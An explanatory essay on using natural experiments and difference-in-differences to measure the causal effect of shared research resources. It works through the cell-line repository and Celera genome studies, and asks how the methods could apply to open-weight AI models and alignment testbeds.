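# Natural experiments on shared research resources, and whether they can measure what causes AI safety research

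## Why the effect of a shared research resource is hard to measure

A shared research resource is a material, dataset, tool, facility or model that many researchers outside the group that made it can use. Examples include repositories of living cells, gene databases and AI models that anyone may download. Governments, charities and companies pay for such resources because they expect them to lead to research, and the usual evidence of success is the number of papers that used the resource. A funder also needs to know whether researchers would have written those papers anyway, either by using a different resource or by getting the same one more slowly.

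Nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same unit (a paper, a cell line, a laboratory) without the change in access, and success stories do not reveal it. *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (Furman and Stern, 2010) describes *Thermus aquaticus*, a bacterium that scientists found in the hot springs of Yellowstone National Park in the late 1960s. A sample went to the American Type Culture Collection, the largest public repository of biological materials, although no one then saw a practical use for it. More than 15 years after the discovery, Kary Mullis used the bacterium in developing the polymerase chain reaction, now a standard way of copying DNA, and he won a Nobel Prize for it in 1993. Furman and Stern regard the repository's long storage of the organism as fundamental to that outcome. They may be right, but a microbe whose enzymes keep working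 through rapid heating and cooling was valuable regardless of who stored it, and some laboratory might have kept its own culture and sent Mullis a sample.

A resource's apparent success can combine two effects. The selection effect is the part due to the resource having already been valuable. The marginal effect is the extra research caused by better access, with the resource's value held fixed. Furman and Stern give university patents as another example of this problem. These patents may be cited more than company patents because the research behind them is more fundamental, or because universities are more open about their findings.

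The same problem arises in AI. Suppose a developer posts a language model online and 500 papers use it over the next two years. Some of the researchers could not have done the work without it. Others would have run the same experiment on a rival model or through a paid interface, but chose this model because it was good. The count of 500 includes both groups, so we can't tell from it how large either group is.

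An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or "weights", people can download, run, alter and inspect. An alignment testbed is a shared environment, benchmark, task suite or deliberately flawed model on which researchers try out safety methods. For instance, they can check whether a detection method finds a flaw planted in a model. Safety research is work meant to make AI systems behave as intended or to detect when they do not. People define its scope differently, so a study that claims an effect on safety research has to state what it counts. Open-weight models and alignment testbeds are both shared research resources, and a long list of safety papers that use one of them is open to the same doubt as a long list of biology papers that use a popular cell line.

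A funder could remove the doubt with a lottery, putting a random half of all new materials into the repository, leaving the rest with their makers and comparing the two groups. Furman and Stern describe this ideal experiment but concede that they cannot carry it out. Economists look instead for a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that changes access for some units and not for others, such as the transfers of whole cell-line collections that Furman and Stern studied. They usually analyse one with difference-in-differences, which takes the change over time in the treated group, whose access changed, and subtracts the change over time in the control group, whose access did not. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) cites a count in which 17 percent of the empirical articles in five leading economics journals mentioned the method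 in 2018.

### Difference-in-differences on four numbers

In an invented example, a repository accepts the cell lines behind a group of papers. These papers averaged 10 citations a year before the deposit and 14 afterwards. Papers on similar subjects whose materials were not deposited went from 5 to 6.

| Citations a year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposited papers | 10 | 14 | 4 |
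| Similar papers | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Gap | 5 | 8 | 3 |

After the deposit, the deposited papers collect 8 more citations than the others. This gap is the effect of the deposit only if the repository took in papers as if at random, so that the two groups would have been cited equally without it. The table is evidence against that, since the deposited papers were already 5 citations ahead before the deposit.

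Citations to the deposited papers rose by 4 after the deposit. This increase equals the effect of the deposit only if nothing else would have changed their citations in the meantime. Something else evidently raised citations to the similar papers, which gained 1 without being deposited. The field may have grown, or the citation database may have begun to cover more journals.

Subtracting the 1 from the 4 gives 3, the difference-in-differences. (Subtracting the old gap from the new one, 8 minus 5, gives the same number.) It measures how much more the deposited papers gained than the similar ones did. Treating it as the effect of the deposit assumes that the deposited papers would also have gained 1 without it, reaching 11 citations instead of the 14 they received. Baker and colleagues set out these three assumptions. None of them follows from the data, and the estimated effect of the repository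 is 8, 4 or 3 citations a year depending on which one is used.

The choice of weights can change an estimate substantially. Baker and colleagues, in the June 2025 version of their guide, compare US counties in states that expanded public health insurance in 2014 with counties in states that did not. Adult mortality was 54.8 deaths per 100,000 lower in the expansion counties the year before the expansion and 54.7 lower in 2014, so the difference-in-differences estimate is 0.1, which is close to zero. When they weight each county by its adult population, the estimate becomes a fall of 2.6 deaths per 100,000, with a standard error of 1.5. The first figure estimates the effect for the average county, and the second estimates it for the average adult. Studies of research resources face the same choice, because an average over papers gives an obscure cell line the same weight as a famous one.

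The method also estimates only the average effect on the treated units, here the papers whose materials someone deposited. A funder who plans to double the repository's size wants to know the effect of adding materials that nobody has yet thought worth depositing, and that effect could be smaller or larger.

### Fixed effects and parallel trends

Actual studies follow many papers over many years, so a regression takes the place of the table. In its simplest form it reads:

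citations of paper *i* in year *t* = level of paper *i* + shift in year *t* + β × (1 if paper *i*'s material is in the repository in year *t*, otherwise 0) + error

The "level of paper *i*" is a paper fixed effect, which absorbs whatever stays constant about the paper, such as the fame of its authors or the lasting importance of its finding. The "shift in year *t*" is a year fixed effect, which absorbs whatever happens to all papers alike. With both included, β is the difference-in-differences. It is exactly 3 in the example because there are two periods with the same papers in both. Furman and Stern also add fixed effects for a paper's age, since citations typically climb for a few years after publication and then decline.

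Paper fixed effects remove the selection effect if it stays constant, but they don't correct for cases where the field is only beginning to notice a paper's importance when the repository acquires its material. The parallel trends assumption, that treated and control groups would have changed alike without the treatment, excludes such cases. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2023) explains the assumption in terms of bias. Selection may give the treated group better outcomes than the control group from the start, but the difference due to selection must be the same in both periods.

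Whether that is believable depends on who decided about access and what they knew. Baker and colleagues distinguish decisions that respond to a unit's long-run level from decisions that respond to its latest fluctuations. A repository curator who acquires the materials behind long-established classics does little harm to the estimate, but one who acquires the materials behind papers whose citations jumped last year can bias it in either direction. If the jump is the start of a climb, the estimate will include the rest of the climb in the deposit's effect. If the jump is a fluke, citations will fall back and the deposit will look useless.

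The arithmetic does not prevent this. Anyone can subtract four numbers, whether or not an accident produced them, and *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) concludes that difference-in-differences should not in general count as a quasi-experimental design. Baker and colleagues similarly observe that parallel trends is only an assumption about how outcomes would have moved without treatment, and need not come from any outside source of variation. In a natural experiment, the accident makes that assumption plausible. If a collection moved because its keeper took a job in another state, it is hard to see why the move would coincide with some other change affecting the papers concerned.

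Another assumption is that the treatment has no effect before it begins, which Roth and colleagues call important and often hidden. If news of a transfer gets out a year early, some laboratories will start planning experiments and others will delay theirs until the material is easier to obtain. The "before" figure then includes part of the response to the transfer.

### What an event study can reveal

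Nobody can test parallel trends directly, because it is a claim about the counterfactual. Economists test something close to it with an event study, which plots the estimated effect for each year before and after the change in access, relative to a reference year, usually the last before the change. *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?* (Hull, 2026) explains that the estimates for later years measure the effect of the treatment, while those for earlier years are used to assess the trends before it. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains that if parallel trends held in the earlier years and nobody anticipated the change, the estimates for those years should be zero apart from noise.

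Suppose deposited papers received 5 more citations than similar papers in each of the three years before the deposit, then 6, 7 and 8 more in the three years after it. Measured against the last year before the deposit, the estimates are 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3. They are flat and then rise, as one would expect if laboratories took time to order the material and publish. Now suppose the gap was 3, 4 and 5 citations before the deposit and again 6, 7 and 8 after it. The estimates become −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, which form a straight line. Comparing only the last year before the deposit with the third year after it gives 3 in both cases, but in the second case the gap grew by one citation a year throughout, so there is no sign that the deposit had any effect.

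A flat line before the change is limited evidence that the two groups would otherwise have kept moving together. Roth and colleagues point out that tests for earlier divergence often have low power, so with few papers and erratic counts they can miss a real divergence. They add that researchers who go ahead only when the test finds no divergence introduce bias, because among all the studies with diverging trends they keep the ones where chance concealed it. The line also covers only the period before the change, and two groups that moved together for ten years can separate in the eleventh for a reason unrelated to access.

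### Why economists model citation counts as ratios

The example so far has used subtraction, but division gives a different answer from the same four numbers. Citations to the deposited papers grew by a factor of 1.4 (14 divided by 10), and citations to the similar papers grew by a factor of 1.2 (6 divided by 5). Dividing 1.4 by 1.2 gives 1.17, an effect of about 17 percent. The deposited papers would have reached 12 citations a year if they had also grown by a factor of 1.2, so the deposit added 2 citations a year. With subtraction, the counterfactual was 11 and the deposit added 3 citations a year, an effect of about 27 percent.

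For citations, the ratio is usually the more natural choice. If a field grows by a fifth and citation habits stay the same, a paper with 5 citations a year gains one and a paper with 10 gains two. Chen and Roth (2022) point out in *Logs with zeros?* that when two groups start from different averages, outside forces are unlikely to add the same absolute amount to both. They replace parallel trends with a ratio version, which assumes that without the treatment, the treated group's average would have changed by the same percentage as the control group's.

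The methods can give widely different results. In the November 2023 version of their paper, Chen and Roth reanalyze Sequeira's study of bribes to customs officers before and after a tariff cut on trade between Mozambique and South Africa. On goods whose tariffs stayed the same, the average bribe fell by 75 percent, from 4,742 to 1,172 meticais. For goods whose tariffs were cut, the same percentage fall would have taken the average from 10,527 to 2,602. The actual average was 465, so by this method the tariff cut reduced bribes by 82 percent. Subtracting the same number of meticais instead would give a counterfactual of 6,957 and a reduction of 93 percent.

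The two versions of parallel trends cannot both hold here. In the citation example, the deposited papers would have reached either 11 or 12, and a researcher has to decide which is the better guess. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) shows that the choice of scale stops mattering only if a condition like parallel trends holds for the entire distribution of untreated outcomes, which is a strong assumption when access was not random. The choice of scale therefore matters much more in a study that compares famous papers with obscure ones than in one whose controls started with similar citation counts.

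Citations are also hard to analyze because many papers receive none in a given year, and zero has no logarithm. A common solution is to add 1 to every count before taking logs. A move from 0 citations to 1 then counts as much as a move from 9 to 19, only because both double the count plus one. Chen and Roth prove that if a treatment changes how many outcomes are zero, such a formula can give an effect of any size, depending on the units of measurement. For example, Sequeira's estimated effect on bribes is −3.7 when they are measured in meticais and −0.11 when they are measured in thousands of dollars.

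Poisson regression avoids the problem by modelling the logarithm of the average count, so it doesn't need to transform the individual zeros. Furman and Stern use a related model, the negative binomial, which allows counts to be more spread out than they would be under a Poisson model. They report incidence-rate ratios, where 1 means no effect and 1.5 means 50 percent more citations. In the invented example, the ratio is 1.17. A few very highly cited papers can still pull a Poisson estimate up or down, because averages of skewed data depend a good deal on the largest values.

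### What citations can and cannot stand for

Economists count citations to measure follow-on research, which is later work that builds on a given resource or finding. Furman and Stern call citations a useful though noisy index of it. Their defence is that most papers in the life sciences are short and include few references that don't bear on the findings, so a citation to the paper that introduced a cell line probably means that the citing researchers used the cells or worked on something closely related. Citations are weaker evidence of follow-on research in fields where reference lists are longer and include more papers out of custom.

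Even in biology, a citation may not mean that researchers built on the cited work. They sometimes cite a paper for strategic reasons or to associate their work with a well-known name. The resource itself may also change how people cite. The American Type Culture Collection lists a research article alongside each material, and researchers who used to cite any of several papers about a cell line may all start citing the listed one. Its citations then rise even though nobody has done an extra experiment. Furman and Stern call this citation substitution and distinguish it from materials substitution, in which laboratories do switch to the deposited cells but would otherwise have done much the same work with similar ones.

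Citation counts don't measure the quality of follow-on research or its influence outside the field, and they miss people who used the resource but published nothing. These gaps are likely to be wider for AI models than for cell lines. Anyone can download an open-weight model, try an idea on it for an afternoon and drop it without publishing anything. Some papers cite a model's technical report only to mention that the model exists. To measure the effect on safety research, someone also has to read the citing papers, or at least sort them by a stated rule, because a citation to a model doesn't show what the citing paper was for.

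### Four premises

An estimate of this kind is the conclusion of an argument, and the argument has four premises. They can fail separately.

*The timing of access is unrelated to promise.* If the repository acquired the cell lines because interest in them was rising, the deposited papers might have gained 3 of the 4 citations anyway, and the deposit would account for only 1. This premise is why researchers are interested in transfers caused by administrative accidents, such as a retirement or an institute-wide budget cut, whose dates don't depend on how the papers were doing.

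Even when the timing of a transfer is accidental, the control group may not show what would have happened without it. A collection reflects one scientist's choices, often in one specialty. If a collection of tumour cells is transferred just as funding for cancer research rises sharply, control papers from a less active specialty will understate what would have happened anyway. Researchers try to match papers on journal, year and subject, but they cannot match on prospects, which they do not observe.

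*The outcome measures real use.* A rise in citations has to reflect research that uses the resource, rather than just a new habit of referring to it. The same applies to other measures, such as downloads, patents or papers that name a model.

*The control group is unaffected.* Baker and colleagues note that in the insurance example, an expansion in one county must not alter deaths in the next. Research papers can affect each other in a similar way, because they compete for the same laboratories' time. Suppose the deposit drew one citation a year away from each similar paper. Without the deposit, those papers would have gone from 5 to 7 citations a year, and subtracting that rise gives an effect on the deposited papers of 2, not 3. A better supply of one cell line can also stimulate work on related lines, which makes the estimate too low. Funders should worry most about displacement, in which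 research moves to the newly opened resource from somewhere else and adds nothing to the total.

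## Moving cell lines into a public collection

Furman and Stern separated the selection effect from the marginal effect by studying cell lines that changed hands because of budget trouble and a change of job. They published their article in the *American Economic Review* in August 2011, nine years after the first draft. In their June 2010 manuscript, they estimate that a paper's citations rose by 57 to 135 percent after its materials entered the American Type Culture Collection. *How research goes viral*, a 2012 MIT News account of the published article, gives the same range and sample. Figures below come from the 2010 manuscript unless another date is given.

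### What a repository replaces

A biologist who wants to build on a published experiment often needs the cells it used. If no repository holds them, the biologist usually writes to the laboratory that made them. That laboratory has little reason to help a rival, or someone who might refute its results, and it may ask for co-authorship in return. It also tends to leave the shipping to poorly paid assistants, who rarely have good tools for checking what is in the vial. Some companies also sell cells, but they prefer the narrow range that is cheap to store and quick to sell.

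Mistakes in this informal trade have spoiled much research. In the 1970s Walter Nelson-Rees and colleagues showed that dozens of widely used cell lines contained HeLa cells, which came from the cervical cancer of Henrietta Lacks, a Baltimore woman who died in 1951. Researchers could believe they were studying healthy lung tissue when they were studying cells from her tumour. In the 2006 working-paper version, Furman and Stern mention more than 300 articles from 1998 to 2000 that still used a supposed oral cancer line called KB, although others had already documented that KB cells were HeLa cells.

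A biological resource center is a repository that collects, checks and distributes living materials. It tests the identity and viability of each material on arrival and periodically afterwards (certification). It supplies researchers on standard terms, so they don't need the goodwill of the scientist who made the material (independent access). It keeps materials that nobody currently wants (preservation) and can spread the cost of equipment and skilled staff over a large stock (scale). The American Type Culture Collection, in Manassas, Virginia, holds more than a million materials and ships more than 250,000 a year.

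A deposit brings all these changes at once, so a funder who reads that deposits raise citations can't tell how much of the increase came from testing the cells and how much from making them easy to order.

### Why three collections moved

The Salk Institute transferred its Tumor Immunology Bank in 1981 because of funding pressure across the institute. The Human Tumor Bank, run by researchers at Sloan-Kettering, a cancer center in New York, moved the same year, also because of institution-wide funding trouble. The third collection belonged to Adi Gazdar, who headed tumour cell biology at the National Cancer Institute. He and his collaborator John Minna took posts at the University of Texas Southwestern, and the American Type Culture Collection took in their materials in 1994.

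None of these causes is obviously linked to demand for a particular cell line. The transfers also covered whole collections, so no curator picked the lines that looked most promising.

The evidence for this account is mostly testimony. Furman and Stern interviewed staff of the American Type Culture Collection, including its president, Raymond Cypess, and its director of cell biology, Robert Hay. The staff knew the collections well, but they worked for the organisation that received them, and the first two transfers had happened about 20 years earlier. Records from the Salk Institute and Sloan-Kettering showing what else they cut, and why, would have been stronger evidence.

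A transfer also depended on a repository wanting the collection. According to the 2006 version, three private university collections were looking for a new home in January 2002, and two of them were defunct by July. If repositories rescue only collections they expect to be useful, the ones available for study are skewed towards useful ones. Paper fixed effects correct for this only if the repositories chose collections for their lasting quality.

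All three tumour collections were already open to other researchers, with no patents or formal transfer agreements, and their keepers actively exchanged materials. The estimates therefore compare a large professional repository with a smaller academic one that works as before. But the Salk Institute might have closed its collection without the transfer, in which case the transfer did more good than the estimates suggest. Depositing cells that had never been shared could also have a larger benefit than these transfers did.

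### Papers older than their deposits

The study depends on the delay between publication and deposit. If scientists had deposited their cells on the day they published, there would be no citations from before the deposit, and the only possible comparison would be with other papers. Furman and Stern linked each material to the article that the repository lists for it, and counted the article's citations before and after the deposit. On average, the papers came out in 1979 and the deposits followed about four years later. The same design could work for any resource that existed for a while before an institution took it in, such as an AI evaluation that someone later ports into a common library.

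A transfer also affects papers at different ages. Suppose two papers, one from 1972 and one from 1980, both had their cells deposited in 1982, when they were 10 and 2 years old. Between the ages of 2 and 9, only the 1980 paper had its cells in the collection. Comparing the two papers' citations over those ages can therefore separate the effect of the deposit from the usual rise and decline of citations as a paper ages.

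The sample has 108 papers linked to deposited materials: 72 from the Salk collection, 30 from Sloan-Kettering and 6 from Gazdar's. Each has one control paper from the same journal and year. Furman and Stern chose the most similar paper using a US National Library of Medicine algorithm that compares titles, abstracts and subject headings. When no paper was similar enough, they took the one printed just before the linked paper. They tracked citations to all 216 papers until 2001.

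*Replication data for: Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (Furman and Stern, 2011), which documents the published study, describes the most-related controls as those whose citation records before the deposit were closest to those of the linked papers. This is hard to reconcile with the June 2010 manuscript, where the linked papers were cited far more than their controls before any transfer. Anyone who reuses the data should establish which rule produced the controls, because matching on earlier citations would remove much of the initial gap.

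Furman and Stern also had to decide when access changed. Word of a transfer spread before the official date, while testing held up some materials for as long as 24 months. They therefore treat the year before the deposit, the year of the deposit and the year after it as a transfer window with its own effect. The "after" period begins in the second year following the deposit. In simplified form, their main model is:

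log of expected citations = level of the paper + effect of the calendar year + effect of the paper's age + ω × (1 during the window, otherwise 0) + ψ × (1 after the window, otherwise 0)

For the control papers, the last two terms are always zero. The effect of the deposit is ψ, and *e*^ψ expresses it as a ratio. For example, the estimate of ψ is 0.81, which gives a ratio of 2.25, or 125 percent more citations.

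### Separating selection from the marginal effect

The main model gives each paper its own level, which absorbs the selection effect, so it can't show how large that effect was. To measure it, Furman and Stern first estimate a version that gives each pair of papers a common level and adds a term for papers whose cells were ever deposited. That term measures how far ahead these papers were before the transfer.

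Before the transfer, papers linked to the deposited cell lines already had 112 percent more citations than similar papers, a ratio of 2.12. After the transfer, their citations rose by a further 71 percent, a ratio of 1.71. Multiplying the two ratios gives 3.63, so an observer who looked only at the later years might credit the repository with a gain of 263 percent when the estimated gain is 71 percent.

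The 112 percent selection figure doesn't measure how selective the repository usually is, because Furman and Stern picked collections that moved by accident and controls that resembled the linked papers.

Their estimates of the marginal effect depend on what the model allows for:

| Model in the June 2010 manuscript | Extra citations after deposit |
|---|---|
| One level for each pair of papers | 71% |
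| A separate level for each paper | 125% |
| The same, with a separate trend for deposited papers | 68% |
| Deposited papers only, five-year calendar periods | 63% |
| Deposited papers only, smooth curves for year and age | 58% |

The last row, rounded down, is the bottom of the authors' reported range. The top, 135 percent, is higher than any full-sample estimate in the manuscript's tables, where the highest is 125 percent, but it matches the main estimate in the 2006 version, which had 127 linked papers and up to two controls for each. In the first draft, from July 2002, Furman and Stern put the effect at 81 percent.

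Even 125 percent is probably too high. When the linked papers are split by the rank of the university that produced them, the estimated gain is 79 percent for the top 50 and 87 percent for the rest. An average for the whole sample would normally lie between these two figures. The models differ slightly in which papers they include, but a main estimate so far above both figures suggests that the result is sensitive to the details of the model.

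The estimates are also imprecise. The manuscript reports the 68 percent estimate as significant at the 5 percent level, with a standard error of 0.44. These are consistent only if the standard error is for the ratio of 1.68 rather than its logarithm. If so, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost no effect to about 180 percent more citations. The same calculation for the 125 percent estimate gives an interval of 64 to 208 percent. Neither interval accounts for the small number of separate transfers in the study.

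### Whether the deposited papers were already pulling ahead

The fall from 125 to 68 percent comes from letting the deposited papers have their own trend. The main model assumes that all papers follow the same citation curve as they age, climbing to a peak in the third or fourth year and then declining. But the deposited papers had more than twice the citations of their controls to begin with, and important papers may stay in use for longer.

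Such a difference would particularly affect this study because the average deposit came about four years after publication. The "before" period therefore consists largely of the climb and the peak, while the "after" period is mostly decline. If the deposited papers were going to fade more slowly anyway, the main model's estimate of the deposit's effect would include that slower fading.

Furman and Stern find that, with the separate trend, the deposited papers gained 2.8 percent a year on the others. This figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but over ten years it would compound to 32 percent. Adding the trend may also remove part of the real effect. If a deposit helps more each year, a straight line fitted through the whole period will absorb some of that growth, and the 68 percent estimate would be too low. Furman and Stern tried to estimate the trend and the growth since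 deposit together but could not distinguish them.

Their event study gives more direct evidence about timing. It shows no clear upward trend in citations in the nine years before the transfer window, and the estimates for those years do not differ significantly from one another. Citations then rose by 40 percent in the first years after the deposit and by more than 125 percent after ten years.

Citations rose slightly two and three years before the window, which could mean that interest in the cells was already growing. In 2006 the authors wrote that this called for "some degree of caution" about treating the transfers as accidental. The June 2010 manuscript describes the rise as noisy and notes that it disappears with a different statistical technique, but drops the warning. With 108 papers, the test could easily have missed a modest earlier rise.

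In a further check, Furman and Stern leave out the control papers and rely on differences in the linked papers' age at deposit. They find a gain of 58 to 63 percent. This avoids the objection that the controls were a poor match, but it requires another assumption. Almost all the deposits took place between 1980 and 1983, so Furman and Stern could not estimate a separate effect for every year and every age. They had to assume that citations in general followed smooth curves or moved in five-year steps. All three collections consisted of tumour cells, so if tumour research expanded abruptly in the early 1980s, the estimated gain would include part of that expansion.

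### Related papers by the same scientists

Furman and Stern also tested whether researchers were merely switching to the listed paper (citation substitution) or to the deposited cells (materials substitution). They reasoned that either switch would reduce citations to some other paper, most likely a related one by the same authors, because scientists often develop several versions of a material.

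For each linked paper, they took the 40 most similar papers according to the library's algorithm and picked the closest one that shared its last author, its first author or several of its middle authors. If researchers were only switching from related papers to the linked ones, citations to the related papers should have fallen, but those citations rose by 75 percent. They also read 30 of the related papers and found that only four to six used the deposited material.

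The 75 percent rise in citations to related papers is good evidence against the simplest forms of switching. Furman and Stern suggest that a deposit may draw attention to a scientist's wider research, but a growing field would produce the same result. If tumour immunology was attracting more researchers in the early 1980s, citations to these scientists' other papers would have gone up whether or not anyone deposited their cells. Part of the 125 percent gain could then also come from the field's growth. In the extreme case where that growth caused the whole rise in related papers, the deposit itself would account for a gain of only 29 percent (2.25 divided by 1.75 is 1.29).

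The test also can't detect losses by other laboratories. A competing group with a similar cell line might have lost users to the repository, but the test covers only papers by the same authors. Furman and Stern reply that these materials were specialised and had few close substitutes outside their own collections. In a 2006 result, however, the estimated effect was considerably larger when the controls were papers on the most similar subjects than when they were neighbouring papers in the journal. This could be because the deposited lines took users from similar ones, although the neighbouring papers may also just be worse controls.

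### Which papers gained, and who cited them

If certification matters, a deposit should help most where researchers have the least reason to trust the original result. After deposit, citations rose by 71 percent for papers in top journals and by 116 percent for papers in other journals, which fits the idea that publication in a top journal already gives researchers reason to trust an experiment. The difference is only significant at the 10 percent level. The 2006 version also found smaller gains for materials that the repository sold at higher prices, which suggests that the cost of getting the cells mattered too.

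Furman and Stern also divided the papers into quarters by how many citations they had at the time of the deposit, allowing for their age and the year. From the least to the most cited quarter, the gains were 81, 143, 101 and 49 percent. They conclude that preserving only the most celebrated materials would be a mistake. Part of the pattern could be a statistical artefact, because some papers in the top quarter probably owed their place to a lucky run of citations that would have ended even without a transfer. Such luck can't explain why the least cited quarter gained less than the two above it.

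After the deposit, the number of institutions citing a paper for the first time each year also rose by 98 percent, the number of new journals by 74 percent and the number of new countries by 91 percent. These numbers would have barely changed if the extra citations had come from laboratories that already knew the material. Easier access for outsiders is a natural explanation, although a catalogue entry can also bring a paper to the notice of people who cite it without ordering anything.

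The most surprising result is that citations from papers that the citation database assigned to several fields rose by 154 percent, while citations from single-field papers fell by 27 percent. Furman and Stern assume that work across several fields is more complex, and argue that certified materials are more valuable to it because more can go wrong. That could explain a smaller gain in single-field work, but it does not readily explain a fall, since the cells had not become harder for specialists to obtain. The fall is only weakly significant, so the true change may be zero. Some specialists may also have moved to broader projects, which would have shifted some citations from the single-field group to the other.

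### The cost of an extra citation

Furman and Stern finish by asking whether a research funder would get more from depositing materials or from paying for another project. They compare the cost of one additional citation in each case.

The figure for research comes from Adams and Griliches, who studied US university biology departments in the 1980s. As Furman and Stern (2007) explain in *A Penny for your Quotes?*, the calculation compares a department's total research spending with the papers it produced and the citations those papers received in five years. This gave a cost of between $2,400 and $4,200 per citation. Furman and Stern use the lowest figure, for the ten leading departments, which is $2,887 after adjusting for inflation.

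They assume that a deposit costs $10,000 per material, the top of a range that the OECD had collected. A paper from a department outside the top ten received an average of 14.3 citations in its first five years. If a deposit raises this by 67.7 percent, the gain is 14.3 × 0.677, or 9.7 citations, at a cost of about $1,030 each. Citations bought with research grants cost 2.8 times as much. The ratio is 4.8 for a paper from a top-ten department and 11.8 for the papers whose cells actually moved. MIT News reported a factor of 10, which is close to the figure for those unusually successful papers. For a funder choosing among ordinary materials, 2.8 is a better starting point.

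Several of these choices bias the calculation against the paper's conclusion. It uses the cheapest research and the most expensive deposit, and counts only five years of citations although the estimated effect was still growing after ten. A typical deposit would pay for itself with 3.5 extra citations, a gain of 24 percent. But the interval around the 68 percent estimate extends almost to zero, so the data do not exclude a gain too small to cover the cost. The estimate is also for tumour lines that specialists had thought worth collecting, and the cells behind a randomly chosen biology paper may attract no orders.

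The comparison is lopsided. The $2,887 is an average, a department's total research spending divided by all the citations it earned, and that spending also trained students and produced the findings in the first place. The $10,000 pays only for the deposit, after somebody else has funded the discovery. A funder can't keep getting this rate of return by moving money from projects to deposits, because without the projects there would soon be nothing new to deposit.

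It is also unclear how much of the repository's costs the $10,000 covers. Furman and Stern call it the cost of accession, meaning the cost of taking a material into the collection, and do not break it down. It may leave out freezers, buildings and decades of storage, which other income could cover. In 2006 they noted that the American Type Culture Collection earned most of its income from services such as holding patented organisms, and its customers paid an average of $223 for each material in the sample. Leaving out the fixed costs may be reasonable for one more deposit in an existing repository. Someone deciding whether to build a repository would have to include them, and the cost per citation would then depend on how many materials the repository eventually held.

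Finally, the calculation gives every citation the same value. A citation from an experiment that was impossible without the cells counts as much as a passing reference, and a citation that moved from a competitor's paper counts as a gain. Furman and Stern acknowledge that they have no direct measure of research productivity and call the exercise speculative. Counting citations can also undervalue a repository. If certification stops a laboratory from spending two years on contaminated cells, it prevents false findings that would have been published and cited.

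## Restricted and open gene data

The cell-line transfers improved access to materials that other scientists could already obtain. During the race to sequence the human genome, a company instead restricted access to its data, and the restriction ended in different years for different genes. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used these differences in timing to estimate that the restriction reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent.

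The article appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in February 2013. The figures below come from the January 2013 revision of the working paper that Williams (2010) first issued in July 2010. The main figures match those in the accepted manuscript, Williams (2012). Older accounts may give different figures. For example, *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation* (2011), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports 35 percent fewer publications, a figure from the 2010 version.

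### The race and the contract

Sequencing a gene means working out the order of the chemical letters in its DNA. The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded consortium, began in 1990 and planned to finish the whole genome by 2005. In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter and his new company, Celera, announced that they would finish it within three years. The public project then moved its own deadline to 2003 and promised a draft before then. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped there, while the public project continued until April 2003, and by then it had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft.

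The public laboratories worked under the Bermuda rules, named after the place where their leaders had met in 1996. The rules required laboratories to post each sequence on an open website within 24 hours, whereas US policy had previously allowed six months. A laboratory that held data back could expect trouble with its next grant application.

Celera used a contract to restrict use of its sequence, which anyone could view online or order on a free DVD after agreeing not to redistribute the data or use them commercially. Academics could use the data for non-commercial research and publish the results. Companies had to negotiate a licence to sell products based on a Celera gene. Smaglik (2000) reported in *Nature* that publicly funded scientists could download up to a million DNA letters without signing anything, while privately funded ones had to sign. Progress Educational Trust's *Celera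 to stop charging for genome data* gives the academic limit as a million letters a week. At that rate, downloading the whole genome of 2.9 billion letters would have taken about 56 years. A typical gene has about 17,000 letters, so the limit hardly mattered to someone studying a single gene.

Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for fuller access, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 for each laboratory. Times Higher Education reported that British universities were about to sign six-figure deals. Customers paid even though they knew that all the data would be free by 2003. Venter said of three drug companies that they "didn't want to wait for it."

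The restriction on a gene ended when the public project sequenced that gene and posted the sequence. Celera's decision to open its database came later, and the study does not use it. Garrett (2005) quotes a report in *Science* that the company was closing its subscription service and releasing its human, rat and mouse data.

### Counting research on each gene

Williams follows 27,882 genes. The "Celera genes" are the 1,682 of them, about 6 percent, for which only Celera had a sequence at the end of 2001.

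Her main source is Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man, a catalogue of links between human genes and traits, including diseases. She counts the papers it cites for each gene, and records whether it lists any link to a trait and whether that link is well established. She uses a directory of genetic testing laboratories to see whether anyone had turned the knowledge into a diagnostic test. For example, the public project sequenced the gene RAX2 in 2001. A 2004 paper linked it to two eye diseases, and several laboratories later offered a test for one of them.

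Counting papers about the gene itself avoids a problem in the cell-line study, where a deposit might have changed which paper people cited, but it misses papers that the catalogue's editors left out. Publications could also have fallen without any loss of research if the contract had shifted work from universities to companies, which publish less. Counting diagnostic tests guards against this error because laboratories that sell tests have a strong reason to list them in the directory. However, the directory is voluntary and incomplete.

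### Genes sequenced in the same year

The simplest comparison is between the Celera genes and the 2,851 genes that the public project sequenced in 2001. The last column of the table adjusts for the number of papers on each gene in each year from 1970 to 2000.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 | Gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publications per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.24 | 2.12 | −0.88 | −0.33 |
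| Any known link to a trait | 40.1% | 56.3% | −16.2 points | −15.8 points |
| Well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% | −2.7 points | −1.7 points |
| Diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | −2.4 points | −1.4 points |

Williams calculates that there would have been about 1,400 more publications and 40 more diagnostic tests if Celera genes had matched other genes on both measures. These totals use the unadjusted gaps. With the adjusted gap, the shortfall is only about 550 publications.

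There was good reason to suspect a selection effect. Celera and most of the public project used shotgun sequencing, which breaks DNA into random pieces and reassembles them, so luck partly determined who sequenced a gene first. But some public laboratories deliberately looked for medically important genes, such as the one behind Huntington's disease. Celera was therefore more likely to be the first to sequence genes that nobody had been looking for.

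Celera's contract could not have affected papers published before 2001, so any difference in those papers between genes with restricted data and genes with open data must have another cause. The number of earlier papers is also a reasonable guide to how promising a gene was. About 70 percent of the genes with a diagnostic test in 2009 already had more than ten publications by 2000, while almost all genes without a test had ten or fewer.

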